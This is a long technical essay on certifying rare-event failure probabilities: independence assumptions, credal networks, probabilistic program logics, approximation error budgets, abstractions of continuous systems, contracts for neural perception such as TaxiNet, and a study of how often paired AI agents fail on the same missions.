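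Finding the best order of removal is NP-hard. For any fixed treewidth, an algorithm can do it in time proportional to the size of the graph, as *Parameterized Complexity Results for Exact Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2014) notes, but the constant factor can be enormous. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* uses another algorithm, which guarantees a width of at most 4w + 1. Table size grows exponentially with width, so for w = 10, where the guaranteed width is 41, the largest table could have 4.4 trillion entries instead of 2,048. The algorithm's running time also contains a factor of w × 3³ʷ, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ for w = 10. In practice, people use heuristics and check the width they get.

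The question an analyst asks can also raise the treewidth. If "the system fails" is a single variable with 1,000 components as its parents, joining the parents connects every pair. A chain of yes-or-no variables avoids this. Each variable records whether all the components so far have failed, so it depends only on the previous variable and one more component. With a common cause, no table needs to cover more than four variables.

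Width also determines how many conditional contracts a component needs. Ten yes-or-no variables at an interface require up to 1,024 contracts per component, and twenty require up to about a million. A shared variable that changes over time is harder to handle because the components may depend on its whole history, and a yes-or-no variable has about a billion possible histories over thirty steps. Analysts then often use approximate factoring, which treats the parts as independent after each step, and they have to account for the resulting error.

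### Probabilities known only as intervals

An analyst rarely knows conditional probabilities exactly. A credal network therefore keeps the graph of a Bayesian network but gives each variable a set of possible distributions for each combination of its parents' values. The simplest such sets restrict each probability to an interval.

Suppose a storm has probability between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, and each of the three barriers fails with probability between 0.3 and 0.6 in a storm and at most 10⁻³ in normal conditions. If failures are independent given the weather, all three fail with probability at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.6³ + 10⁻⁹, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. The lower limit is 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.3³ = 1.35 × 10⁻⁶. The upper limit is 32 times the lower, but the limits still show that the system misses its target, since even the lower one is above it.

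"Independent" can mean more than one thing when probabilities are intervals. De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, distinguishes two main meanings:

- Complete independence assumes that one true distribution exists, that the variables are exactly independent in it, and that only its numbers are uncertain. The more common notion of strong independence adds mixtures of such distributions, which makes no difference to most bounds.
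- Epistemic irrelevance requires only that learning one variable's value leaves the set of possible distributions for the other unchanged. The true probability may still move within that set.

In De Bock's example, each of two coins lands heads with probability between ¼ and ¾. Epistemic irrelevance allows a joint distribution in which the coins differ with probability ¾. In this distribution, the first coin lands heads with probability ¼ if the second lands heads, and ¾ if the second lands tails. Both values are inside the interval, but the coins are not independent. The lowest possible probability that the coins agree is therefore ¼ under epistemic irrelevance, whereas complete independence raises it to ⅜.

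The choice of notion makes no difference to the three barriers. The probability that all three fail is the first one's failure probability, times the second's given that the first has failed, times the third's given that both have. Under either notion, each factor can reach its upper limit but not exceed it. The choice also makes no difference to the upper bound for any system in which an extra component failure never helps, but it does matter when the outcome depends on whether components agree, as when an alarm sounds only if two sensors give different readings.

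The choice between strong independence and epistemic irrelevance can also matter when the analyst updates on an observation. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, give a network of four yes-or-no variables in which one observation changes the probability of a related event. After the observation, that probability is at least 4/7 under strong independence, but the lower bound falls to 13/28 under epistemic irrelevance, because the chance of the observation may vary within its interval according to whether the event is true. An analyst would therefore need strong independence to certify that the event is more likely than not.

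Bounds can be easier to compute under epistemic irrelevance, the weaker notion, than under strong independence. Mauá and colleagues prove that computing sharp bounds under strong independence is NP-hard even when the graph is a tree and each variable has at most three values. Under epistemic irrelevance, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for trees. In more general graphs, the problem is hard under either notion. De Bock gives a linear program that works for any graph under epistemic irrelevance, but its size grows exponentially with the number of variables.

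Epistemic irrelevance allows every distribution that complete independence allows. An analyst who believes complete independence holds can therefore calculate the bound under epistemic irrelevance, which is easier for a tree, and the result will be valid, though perhaps too wide.

### Proving independence from a program's text

So far, we have taken the independence from a graph that someone drew. If the model is a program that samples random values, we can instead prove independence from the program's text.

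*A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (Barthe, Hsu and Liao, 2019) adapts a logic that programmers use to reason about computer memory. In the original logic, the formula P ∗ Q means that P and Q hold for two parts of memory that do not overlap. In the probabilistic version, it means that the variables split into two independent groups, one satisfying P and the other Q. A newly drawn random value is independent of everything before it, as long as its distribution does not depend on earlier random values. If a command touches only one group, whatever the proof has established about the other still holds, by the "frame rule". The paper uses the logic to prove the security of cryptographic protocols, where an observer learns nothing about a secret if what they see is independent of it.

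Barriers with a common cause are not independent, so a proof about them needs conditional independence. Li, Ahmed and Holtzen (2023), in *Lilac*, added an operator for statements that hold given each value of a random variable. One of their examples is a program with the same structure as the one below, but with fair coins. Here z is a storm, x and y are faults in two barriers, and a and b record whether each barrier fails:

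```
z := flip(0.0001)
x := flip(0.001)
y := flip(0.001)
a := x or z
b := y or z
```

The proof that a and b are independent given z has four steps.

1. Each flip is a fresh draw, so z, x and y are mutually independent.
2. Fix the value of z. Since x and y are independent of z, they keep their probabilities and remain independent of each other.
3. If z is true, a and b are both true. Constants are independent of everything, including each other.
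4. If z is false, a equals x and b equals y, which are independent by step 2.

Another of Lilac's rules averages a conditional expectation over the values of the variable. The probability that both barriers fail is 1 in a storm and 10⁻⁶ otherwise, so the overall probability is 10⁻⁴ × 1 + 0.9999 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. The proof derives both the conditional contracts and the justification for multiplying them from five lines of code.

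Whether two variables are independent can depend on the probabilities in a program as well as its text. *Bluebell* (Bao, D'Osualdo and Farzan, 2024) gives the example of a one-bit message m encrypted with a key k from a fair coin flip. The ciphertext c equals k if m is 0 and the opposite of k if m is 1. The program calculates c from m, but the two are independent because c is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever m is. If the coin landed heads with probability 0.51, c would reveal a little about m.

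Bluebell combines conditioning with a technique for comparing two programs by matching their random draws. This can show that one program returns "true" at least as often as another without calculating either probability. In a safety model, the same technique might show that a redesigned system fails no more often than the old one. *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2026) presents a logic that expresses independence without the ∗ connective.

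### Adding failure probabilities instead

Many proofs do not need independence. *A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) attaches a number β to each statement about a program. The statement means that a program started in a state satisfying Φ ends in a state satisfying Ψ, except with probability at most β. When one command follows another, their values of β add. A loop that runs at most k times, with β for each pass, therefore has a bound of k × β. The series system of 1,000 components is such a loop, so its bound is 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶.

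Φ and Ψ describe single states and contain no probabilities, so much of the proof is ordinary program verification. The rules also apply when an adversary chooses later inputs after seeing earlier outputs. For example, Barthe and colleagues verify an algorithm that adds random noise to the scores of several options, to protect private data, and returns the option with the highest noisy score. With 1,000 options, lowering the allowed failure probability β from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ multiplies the guaranteed margin of error by only 1.8, because the margin grows with the logarithm of 1/β.

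For the two barriers, the three ways of calculating compare as follows.

| Method | Both barriers fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence given z (exact) | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.002099 |
| Union-bound logic | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.0021 |
| Treating a and b as independent (invalid) | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.002199 |

The union-bound logic gives a nearly exact bound for a series system, but one that is eleven times too high for a redundant system. To show that the barriers do not both fail, a proof has to exclude the storm, which adds 10⁻⁴ to the bound, and one of the two faults, which adds 10⁻³. The logic has no rule for multiplying the probabilities of the two faults. An analyst can still use it for the parts where adding probabilities is enough, since *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (2018) shows how to translate union-bound proofs into a more general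 logic whose assertions can describe whole distributions.

### Separate draws in the text and in the world

A proof of independence is most useful in a long program, where two components may read the same variable through several layers of code. If a later edit makes both barriers depend on one sensor, the old proof fails, and the engineers learn of the new common cause before anyone relies on the product. Barthe and colleagues' logic covers only programs that always finish, because independence is difficult to handle when a program may run forever.

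The proof starts from the definition of the flip command, which makes every draw independent. Li and colleagues define Lilac's mathematics so that each draw uses its own unused part of an infinite supply of randomness. Real machines have no such supply, so two simulators that seed their random number generators from the same clock reading may produce identical "random" faults, even though the program text contains two separate draws.

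Anyone who writes x and y as separate flips for physical barriers is claiming that nothing outside the program affects both faults. A reviewer can at least find that claim on two particular lines and ask what supports it. If the barriers contain valves from the same defective batch, the proof is still correct for the program, but the probability of a bad batch should be counted in r until someone adds the batch to the model as another variable.

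## How approximation errors add up across components and time

Exact splitting takes too much computation when most components affect one another, even weakly. Sparse connections may not prevent this, because dependence spreads over time. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, give an example in which each variable directly affects only a few others, yet all the variables are correlated by the third time step. The analyst then has to replace the exact distribution, or the model itself, with something simpler and bound the resulting error. For a target of 10⁻⁶, the total error from all components and time steps has to stay well below 10⁻⁶.

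### A budget for additive error

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a barrier fails with probability 0.0010 in one model and 0.0012 in another, the distance is 0.0002. If an approximate model is within distance t of the true model, the true failure probability is at most the approximate probability plus t.

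Suppose a model has 1,000 components and runs for 10,000 steps, and the approximation slightly changes the distribution of each component's random draw at each step. The run then has 10⁷ draws. If the analyst allows a total error of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the target, each draw may be off by only 10⁻¹⁴.

The errors add because one can run the true and approximate models side by side and make their draws agree as often as possible. Draws from two distributions at distance δ can be made to agree except with probability δ. Both models stay in the same state until a pair of draws differs, so their outcomes differ with probability at most the sum of the δs. *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018) contains a short proof of this kind for independent components. The argument also works across time, as long as each δ bounds the error of its draw whatever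 happened before it.

An error of 10⁻¹⁴ is only about 45 times the gap between 1 and the next larger double-precision number. Nobody could reach that accuracy by sampling, since estimating a probability near one half that precisely would take about 2.5 × 10²⁷ trials.

The sum of the component errors can overstate the true distance. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proved that for independent components the true distance is at least about the square root of the sum of the squared errors. For 10⁷ equal errors, this lower bound is about 3,000 times smaller than the sum. No formula that uses only the component errors can determine where the true distance falls between the two, because it is near the lower bound for some systems and near the sum for others. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) notes that this is true even when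 all the components are identical.

Unfortunately, errors from leaving out rare failures add up almost in full. If a fair coin is used to approximate one that lands heads with probability 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁴, the total variation distance after 10⁷ tosses is only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, because ordinary variation in the number of heads hides most of the bias. But if the approximation leaves out a failure that has probability 10⁻¹⁴ in each draw, the probability that the failure has happened after 10⁷ draws is about 10⁻⁷, the full sum of the per-draw errors.

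Like the sum of failure probabilities for a series system, the sum of errors becomes a looser bound as it grows. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) gives a tight bound for a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a program predicts its long-run reward from an imperfect model. This bound grows less than proportionally to the model's error. For errors as small as our budget allows, a tighter bound would improve very little on the sum.

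### How random mixing shrinks old errors

Boyen and Koller wanted to track a system over a long period without letting the errors pile up. Their method keeps a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the system's present states, and updates it in three steps:

1. Carry the approximate belief forward through the model's transition probabilities.
2. Adjust it for any new observations.
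3. Divide the variables into groups, calculate each group's marginal distribution, and replace the joint belief with the product of these marginals.

The third step, called projection, keeps the belief small but discards the dependence between groups. In freeway traffic, for example, each vehicle could be a group.

Boyen and Koller measure the error by relative entropy. If φ is the true distribution and ψ the approximate one, the divergence is

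D(φ‖ψ) = Σ φ(s) ln(φ(s)/ψ(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal. It shrinks over time because random transitions make the system forget where it was. To measure how fast, take any two states and compare their distributions over next states. For each next state, take the smaller of the two probabilities, and add these up. The mixing rate γ is the lowest total for any pair of starting states.

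Suppose a working pump fails with probability 10⁻⁹ per step and a failed one returns to service with probability 0.1. The smaller probabilities are 0.1 for "working" and 10⁻⁹ for "failed", so γ is just over 0.1. The contraction theorem states that one step reduces the divergence to at most 1 − γ times its previous value. If each projection adds at most ε, the expected divergence is at most

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ,

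however long the system runs. For the pump, the errors can never add up to more than about ten times the error of one projection. The expectation averages over possible observations, and after an unlikely series of observations the error can be much larger. A verifier who only predicts from the model makes no observations, so this complication disappears.

The mixing rate of a large system can be tiny even if each part mixes quickly. If thirty yes-or-no variables each flip independently with probability 0.05 per step, each has a mixing rate of 0.1, but the whole system's rate is at most 0.2¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Two states that differ in every variable rarely lead to the same next state, because many variables would have to flip at once.

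Boyen and Koller found a way around this that requires only the approximate belief to be a product over the groups, while the true one may have any dependence. If the groups evolve independently, the whole system then contracts at the rate of its slowest group. If they interact, let γ be the lowest mixing rate of any group, r the largest number of groups that one group depends on, and q the largest number that one group influences, counting itself in both cases. The guaranteed contraction rate is then

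γ* = (γ/r)^q.

A group that influences many others therefore weakens the guarantee exponentially.

They tested the method on a model for monitoring freeway traffic, whose belief state has ten variables in two weakly connected groups of five. Each update took 0.11 seconds, compared with 1.72 for the exact calculation. In a typical run, the divergence averaged 0.0007, with a peak of 0.065, and did not appear to grow. Over eight runs, the choice of groups mattered a great deal:

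| Group sizes | Average measured divergence | Guaranteed contraction rate γ* |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.0006 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3, 2, 4, 1 | 0.015 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3, 3, 4 (ignoring the connections) | 0.13 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

On a model of a water purification plant, the divergence averaged 0.006 over 3,000 steps, and the updates were 31 times faster than exact ones. Letting the groups overlap, so that they were independent only given their shared variables, reduced the average divergence to 0.0015 but cut the speedup to 13 times.

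The measured errors are much lower than the theory predicts, as Boyen and Koller acknowledge. For the best grouping in the freeway model, the theorem's bound, ε/γ*, is 25 million times ε. A transition never increases the divergence, so the sum of the projection errors is also a valid bound, and it is smaller than ε/γ* for the first 25 million steps. The experiment is good evidence that the method tracks traffic well, but it does not give a guaranteed bound that is comparably tight.

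### Small divergence, large ratio

A bound on the divergence also has to become a bound on the failure probability. The usual tool is Pinsker's inequality, which *Testing thresholds for high-dimensional sparse random geometric graphs* (2021) states as

2 × (total variation distance)² ≤ D.

(Boyen and Koller print a version with an extra factor of ln 2, which is correct only for a divergence measured in bits.) A divergence of 10⁻⁶ therefore guarantees only that the total variation distance is below about 7 × 10⁻⁴, which is 700 times the target. To guarantee a distance of 10⁻⁷ this way, the divergence must be at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. With the freeway model's best grouping, each projection could then add at most 8 × 10⁻²².

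Pinsker's inequality gives one bound for all events, but an analyst can get a tighter bound for a single event that the approximate model makes very unlikely. Merging the states into "failed" and "not failed" never increases the divergence, so a limit on the divergence also limits the true failure probability. If the approximate failure probability is 10⁻⁹ and the divergence is at most 10⁻⁶, the true failure probability is at most about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, which would meet the target. With a divergence of 0.0007, the freeway average, that limit rises to about 7 × 10⁻⁵.

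Even when the divergence is small, the probability of a rare event can be badly wrong, as the barriers and storms from the previous section show. If projection puts each barrier in its own group, it multiplies the marginals, which makes the probability of a triple failure 12,500 times too low. Yet the divergence between the two distributions is only about 0.00017, a quarter of the freeway average. Divergence weights each ratio by the probability of the state, so a huge error in a very rare state adds little to the divergence.

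The mixing argument also applies to the system's state at one moment, while a certificate usually covers a whole period. To calculate the probability of any failure during the period, the model needs a variable that records whether the system has ever failed, and this variable stays set after the first failure. If the system fails with probability 10⁻¹⁰ per step, the variable's mixing rate is 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by that rate makes the bound too large to be useful, so the analyst has to add up the errors from each step instead.

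### Dividing continuous variables into bins

Temperatures, speeds and positions have infinitely many possible values, so a model checker needs a finite abstraction. The usual construction divides each variable's range into bins and treats every point in a bin like one representative point.

Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar (2015), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes*, divide each variable separately and store the result as a Bayesian network that links one time step to the next. The random disturbances to different variables must be independent. The finite model then gives the probability of staying in a safe region for T steps, with an error of at most

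T × (M × v + Σ Oᵢδᵢ).

Here v is the volume of the mismatch between the bins and the safe region, and M is an upper bound on the probability density there. The width of the bins for variable i is δᵢ, and Oᵢ measures how strongly that variable affects the next step. The bound is a sum that grows in proportion to the number of steps. If each variable affects only a few others, it also grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

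In the paper's example, each variable has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps, and depends on itself and the variable before it. An older method, which ignores the model's structure, has an error bound with a factor that grows about fourfold with each added variable. For four variables and a certified error of 0.2, the older method needs 290,000 bins per variable and 4.8 × 10⁴³ stored probabilities. The network needs 8,500 bins per variable and 1.8 × 10¹² stored probabilities. The paper puts the network's storage at about 8 gigabytes, but at eight bytes per probability it would be about 14 terabytes. The network calculation would take 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, or about 110 years at a trillion per second.

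An error of 0.2 is far too large for our purposes. Reducing it to 10⁻⁷ would require bins two million times narrower, which means 17 billion bins per variable and about 10³¹ stored probabilities.

### Moving the error into the safety margin

Another approach measures the error as a distance between the outputs of the real and the abstract system. Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Compositional (In)Finite Abstractions for Large-Scale Interconnected Stochastic Systems*, build a finite abstraction of each component and then bound the mismatch for the whole network. If both systems start in the same state, the probability that their outputs ever differ by ε or more within T steps is at most

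1 − (1 − ψ/α(ε))ᵀ,

as long as ψ is small enough compared with α(ε). The number ψ limits the error that the bins add in one step, and α converts a distance into the same units. While the bound is small, it grows almost in proportion to T.

The method requires a small-gain condition, which means that a mismatch must shrink as it passes around any loop of components. Each component must also be stable, so that two copies of it with the same inputs and disturbances move closer together. Under these conditions, the error stays finite when the disturbances are small, whereas Soudjani and colleagues' bound grows without limit.

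In one case study, 1,000 rooms form a circle, each with a heater and a temperature between 19 and 21 degrees. With bins 0.005 degrees wide, the real and abstract temperatures stay within 0.5 degrees of each other for 100 steps with probability at least 98%. The formula gives 98% if the bin error is measured from the bin's centre. For a second network, with 20 components and 100 dimensions, the probability is at least 92% for the same distance and number of steps.

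Lavaei and colleagues claim that their error does not depend on the number of components, because it uses the largest component error instead of the sum. But their proof replaces the expected value of a maximum with the maximum of the expected values, which is not valid in general. For instance, the higher of two dice averages about 4.5, although each die averages 3.5.

Summing the component errors would be safe, since the largest of several non-negative errors cannot exceed their total. Related methods based on dissipativity conditions, which limit how much mismatch the components can pass to one another, use weighted sums, so their bounds grow with the size of the network. Putting the plain sum of the 1,000 room errors into the formula above gives a bound of practically 1 after 100 steps.

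For the rooms, a simpler argument gives a much tighter bound. Both models use the same heater settings and random disturbances, so these cancel when we subtract one model's temperatures from the other's. A room's new mismatch is at most 0.4 times its old one, plus 0.1 times that of each neighbour, plus a rounding error of 0.0025 degrees. If no room's mismatch exceeds m, then none exceeds 0.6m + 0.0025 at the next step. The mismatch therefore never exceeds 0.00625 degrees while the temperatures stay in range, whatever the number of rooms or steps.

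With the published bound, the analyst has to add almost 0.02 to the failure probability, nearly 20,000 times the target. The simpler argument removes this addition. If the abstract temperatures stay between 19.00625 and 20.99375 degrees with some probability, the real ones stay between 19 and 21 with at least that probability. The safe range for the abstract temperatures is slightly narrower, but this matters little unless the system often comes very close to its limits.

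The failure probability of the abstract network still has to be bounded, and with 400 bins per room the network has about 10²⁶⁰² joint states. The small-gain method also requires knowing how the components connect. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a newer method that works without this knowledge, but lists networks whose connections are both unknown and changing over time as an open problem.

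### Putting the error inside the model

Recent work often avoids a separate error term by using interval models, in which each transition has a lower and an upper probability that hold for every point in the bin. The calculation assumes the worst values in these ranges. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* that bounds that accumulate error can become too conservative over long periods.

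One method builds interval models from recorded transitions and stores a separate set of intervals for each variable instead of one for every joint state. On five test systems with up to four dimensions, it certified a probability of success up to 25 percentage points higher than an ordinary interval model did, and used up to 23 times less memory. It requires independent disturbances for each variable and known limits on how sharply the system responds to changes in its state. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) also requires independent disturbances. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) tightens the guarantees differently, by also limiting the probability of reaching whole clusters of states.

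Gains of 25 percentage points show that these results are far from a target of 10⁻⁶. Intervals estimated from data also have a minimum width. As with tests for joint failures, limits near 10⁻⁶ would require millions of trials, here for each region of the state space.

### Multiplicative error

Suppose instead that every local probability in the approximate model is correct to within a factor of 1 + d. The probability of one complete run is a product of N local probabilities, so it is correct to within a factor of (1 + d)ᴺ. The probability of an event is a sum over runs, so the same factor applies to it. If the total factor is 1.1 and the calculated failure probability is 10⁻⁹, the true probability is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.

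The factor grows quickly unless d is tiny, just as the excess weight in a weighted assumption builds up over a long run. With 10⁷ local probabilities, keeping the total factor to 1.1 requires d to be at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁹. Compared with the additive budget, this is easier to meet for common events and harder for rare ones:

| | Additive budget | Multiplicative budget |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted error in the result | 10⁻⁷ | 10% of its value |
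| Permitted error in a local probability of 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Permitted error in a local probability of 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Permitted error in a local probability of 0 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 |

The last row is the main difficulty. The approximate probability of a transition must be zero exactly when the true one is. An upper bound on failure requires only that the true probability never exceed (1 + d) times the approximate one. The approximation may then allow impossible transitions, but it must not rule out possible ones.

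Boyen and Koller use a one-sided condition of this kind to check their projection error. It requires the logarithm of the ratio of the belief before projection to the belief after it to be at most ε for every state. If this holds at every step and there are no observations, the true probability of any state after t steps is at most e^(εt) times the approximate one. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the factor is about 1.1 after 10,000 steps. The projection that separated the three barriers badly violates the condition, with a ratio of 12,500 for a triple failure, so checking the condition reveals an error that was not apparent from the divergence.

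An analyst can also combine the two budgets, which in the table are equally strict for a local probability of about 10⁻⁶. The analyst can leave out the rarest transitions, as long as those left out of any one draw have a total probability of at most 10⁻¹⁴, and keep the rest accurate within the factor 1 + d. If the approximate model then gives a failure probability of f, the true one is at most 1.1f + 10⁻⁷, so the system meets its target if f is at most about 8 × 10⁻⁷.

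Relative accuracy has to come from calculation, because sampling is far too slow. Estimating a local probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% takes about 10¹¹ trials. Calculations that only add and multiply positive numbers keep relative error small. In double precision, rounding changes the result by at most about one part in a billion after ten million such operations in a row. But a program that stores success probabilities can lose a small failure probability. For example, 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ rounds to exactly 1 in double precision, so the failure probability becomes 0.

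## Contracts for learned components and AI agents

Every component so far came with a model or program text that an analyst could examine. A neural network that estimates position from camera images comes with nothing comparable. It can have millions of parameters, and its developers usually train it on labelled examples without writing a specification. To write a contract for such a network, analysts either measure how often it errs, or work out what the rest of the system needs from it and check this while the system runs. AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, raise the same difficulty, and several agents in one system often share a model.

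### A table in place of a neural network

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aeroplane near the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the plane's heading and distance from the line. A controller then steers the plane left, right or straight ahead, and the camera takes the next image. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

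Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They divided distances into five ranges and headings into three, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images, and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true value. For heading, the results were:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
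|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They combined these tables with simple models of the controller and the plane and used PRISM to calculate the probability that the plane breaks a limit. The tables' size depends only on the number of possible estimates, so a network with a thousand times as many parameters would be no harder to analyse. A calculation over 30 time steps took less than 0.1 seconds.

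Suppose the plane in the published model starts on the line and points straight ahead. The controller wrongly steers right with probability 0.266, mostly because the network misclassifies "straight" as "left". The plane is then right of the line and heading right, and the controller steers right again with probability 0.037, which takes the plane past its heading limit. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 0.0098 that the plane breaks the limit within two steps, nearly 10,000 times our target of 10⁻⁶.

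Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, a set of rules that reject an image if the network's internal values match a pattern associated with large errors. About 82% of the images passed. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row (ten in the published code). With the guard, the same two-step calculation gives a probability of about 0.0043, less than half the earlier one.

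These results depend on several independence assumptions. The model draws a new error at every step and treats errors in distance and heading as independent, even though one network computes both from the same image. It also treats repeated readings as independent, which puts the probability of ten failed checks in a row at 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but low sun could spoil all ten images at once. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume a fixed distribution of images and independent test samples.

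The zero in the table is also uncertain. None of the 2,101 images of a plane heading left produced the estimate "right", which shows with 95% confidence only that the probability of this error is below about 0.0014. A probability that high would add about 10⁻⁴ to the two-step result, a hundred times the target. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, but they ignored transitions that never occurred in the data. Their calculation also exceeded its two-hour limit when set to more than four time steps.

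A later study, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and builds a separate table for each. These tables work as conditional contracts, with lighting as the shared variable. For comparison, the study also uses a pooled model that draws the lighting afresh at every step.

Pooling can underestimate the probability of an accident. Suppose one run in ten takes place in the dark, where the network misreads each image with probability 0.2, and the rest take place in bright light, where it makes no errors. If an accident requires three misreadings in a row, the probability of an accident in a given three steps is 0.1 × 0.2³ = 8 × 10⁻⁴. The pooled model uses the average error rate of 0.02 and gives 0.02³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times too low because it assumes the light can change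 between images.

### An assumption in place of a neural network

An analyst can avoid measuring error rates by asking which sequences of estimates would keep the plane safe. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate these sequences from models of the controller and the plane alone:

1. Check the system with perfect perception, to find and fix faults that have nothing to do with the network.
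2. Mark as unsafe every state from which an accident can follow before the network gives its next estimate.
3. Group together the states that the same sequence of observations could lead to, and mark the whole group as unsafe if any of its members is.
4. Remove the unsafe groups, which leaves an automaton that accepts only safe sequences.

The result is the weakest assumption, meaning that it allows every sequence of estimates that it safely can. It satisfies one premise of the assume-guarantee rule by construction. The other premise is that the real camera and network always meet the assumption, and nobody can prove this for such a complex component. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead use the automaton as a run-time monitor that checks each estimate against the allowed sequences.

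The monitor usually can't access the plane's true position, which is why the system needs the network. The monitor therefore has to reject any sequence of estimates that could lead to an accident on some possible path. In the taxiing model above, the estimates determine the steering commands and therefore the path. Two right turns from a straight start break the heading limit, so after the first, the monitor would reject an estimate that calls for another. This prevents the accident that had a probability of 0.0098, without any data on how often the network errs.

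The guarantee now depends on the model of the plane's movement. If ice makes the plane slide, the monitor may accept a sequence that ends off the taxiway. The system also needs a safe response to an alarm, such as braking, and that response needs its own contract. Frequent alarms would make the system useless, so Păsăreanu and colleagues use measured error rates to estimate how often the monitor would interrupt.

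### Combining monitors' confidence

A proof of safety often depends on several assumptions, such as limited sensor noise and accurate estimates of position. In 2022 Ivan Ruchkin and colleagues proposed confidence composition, in which a separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds. A function then combines these probabilities according to the logical formula whose truth makes the system safe. When a calibrated monitor outputs 0.9, its assumption holds 90% of the time. The group's theory bounds the calibration error of the combined monitor.

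Suppose two monitors give confidences of 0.95 and 0.90 that their assumptions hold. If safety requires both assumptions, the combined confidence is 0.855 under independence, and the Fréchet lower bound, which doesn't assume independence, is 0.85. If either assumption is enough, the combined confidence is 0.995 under independence, but the lower bound is 0.95. The permitted failure probability then rises from 0.005 to 0.05, so unknown dependence again weakens the guarantee mainly when the system relies on redundancy.

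Even the Fréchet bounds hold only on average here. A monitor's output is calibrated over all the occasions on which it gives that output, and a second monitor can single out occasions on which the output is too high. When a camera monitor outputs 0.9 and a fog sensor gives a high reading, the true probability may be 0.6. Very high confidence is also hard to calibrate, because checking an output of 0.999999 would take millions of occasions with that output.

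### Agents that fail together

Developers often have one AI agent check another's work. To find out how much this helps, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often pairs of agents failed on the same mission. Their August 2026 paper is an unreviewed preprint by three independent researchers, one of whom also lists a company affiliation. They registered their hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data, and scored the results with ordinary code rather than a language model.

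The main experiment had 18,000 missions, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. In each mission, one agent did its part and passed the result to a second agent. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from a different vendor, for 6,000 missions each.

| | Same model | Same vendor | Different vendor |
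|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent's model | Mistral Small 24B | Ministral 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| First agent fails | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Second agent fails | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Both fail | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Both fail, if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 2,177 of the 2,418 missions where at least one failed. If the second agent had been a backup, it would have reduced the failure probability only from 39.4% to 36.3%. Replacing the second agent's model significantly weakened the association between their failures, both here and in two other arrangements of agents, but the association remained strong. Even with a model from a different vendor, both agents failed more than twice as often as they would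 have if their failures were independent.

The shares in the table are a misleading guide to how a change of vendor affects joint failure. The share is higher with a change of vendor (79.4% against 73.6%), but Ministral 8B fails far more often than the other models, and its many solo failures lower the share. The odds ratio avoids this problem. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The two replacement models' odds ratios did not differ significantly in the main experiment, and the two other arrangements gave no consistent difference either. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that a change of vendor would help, and they report that the prediction failed.

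Some of the association in the main experiment may come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second one's task harder. The handoff cannot explain all of it, because the same pattern appeared where the agents never saw each other's output. In one of these arrangements, two of the three agents kept the same model, and the association between them did not change significantly when the third agent's model changed. This suggests that differences between the experimental runs did not cause the main result.

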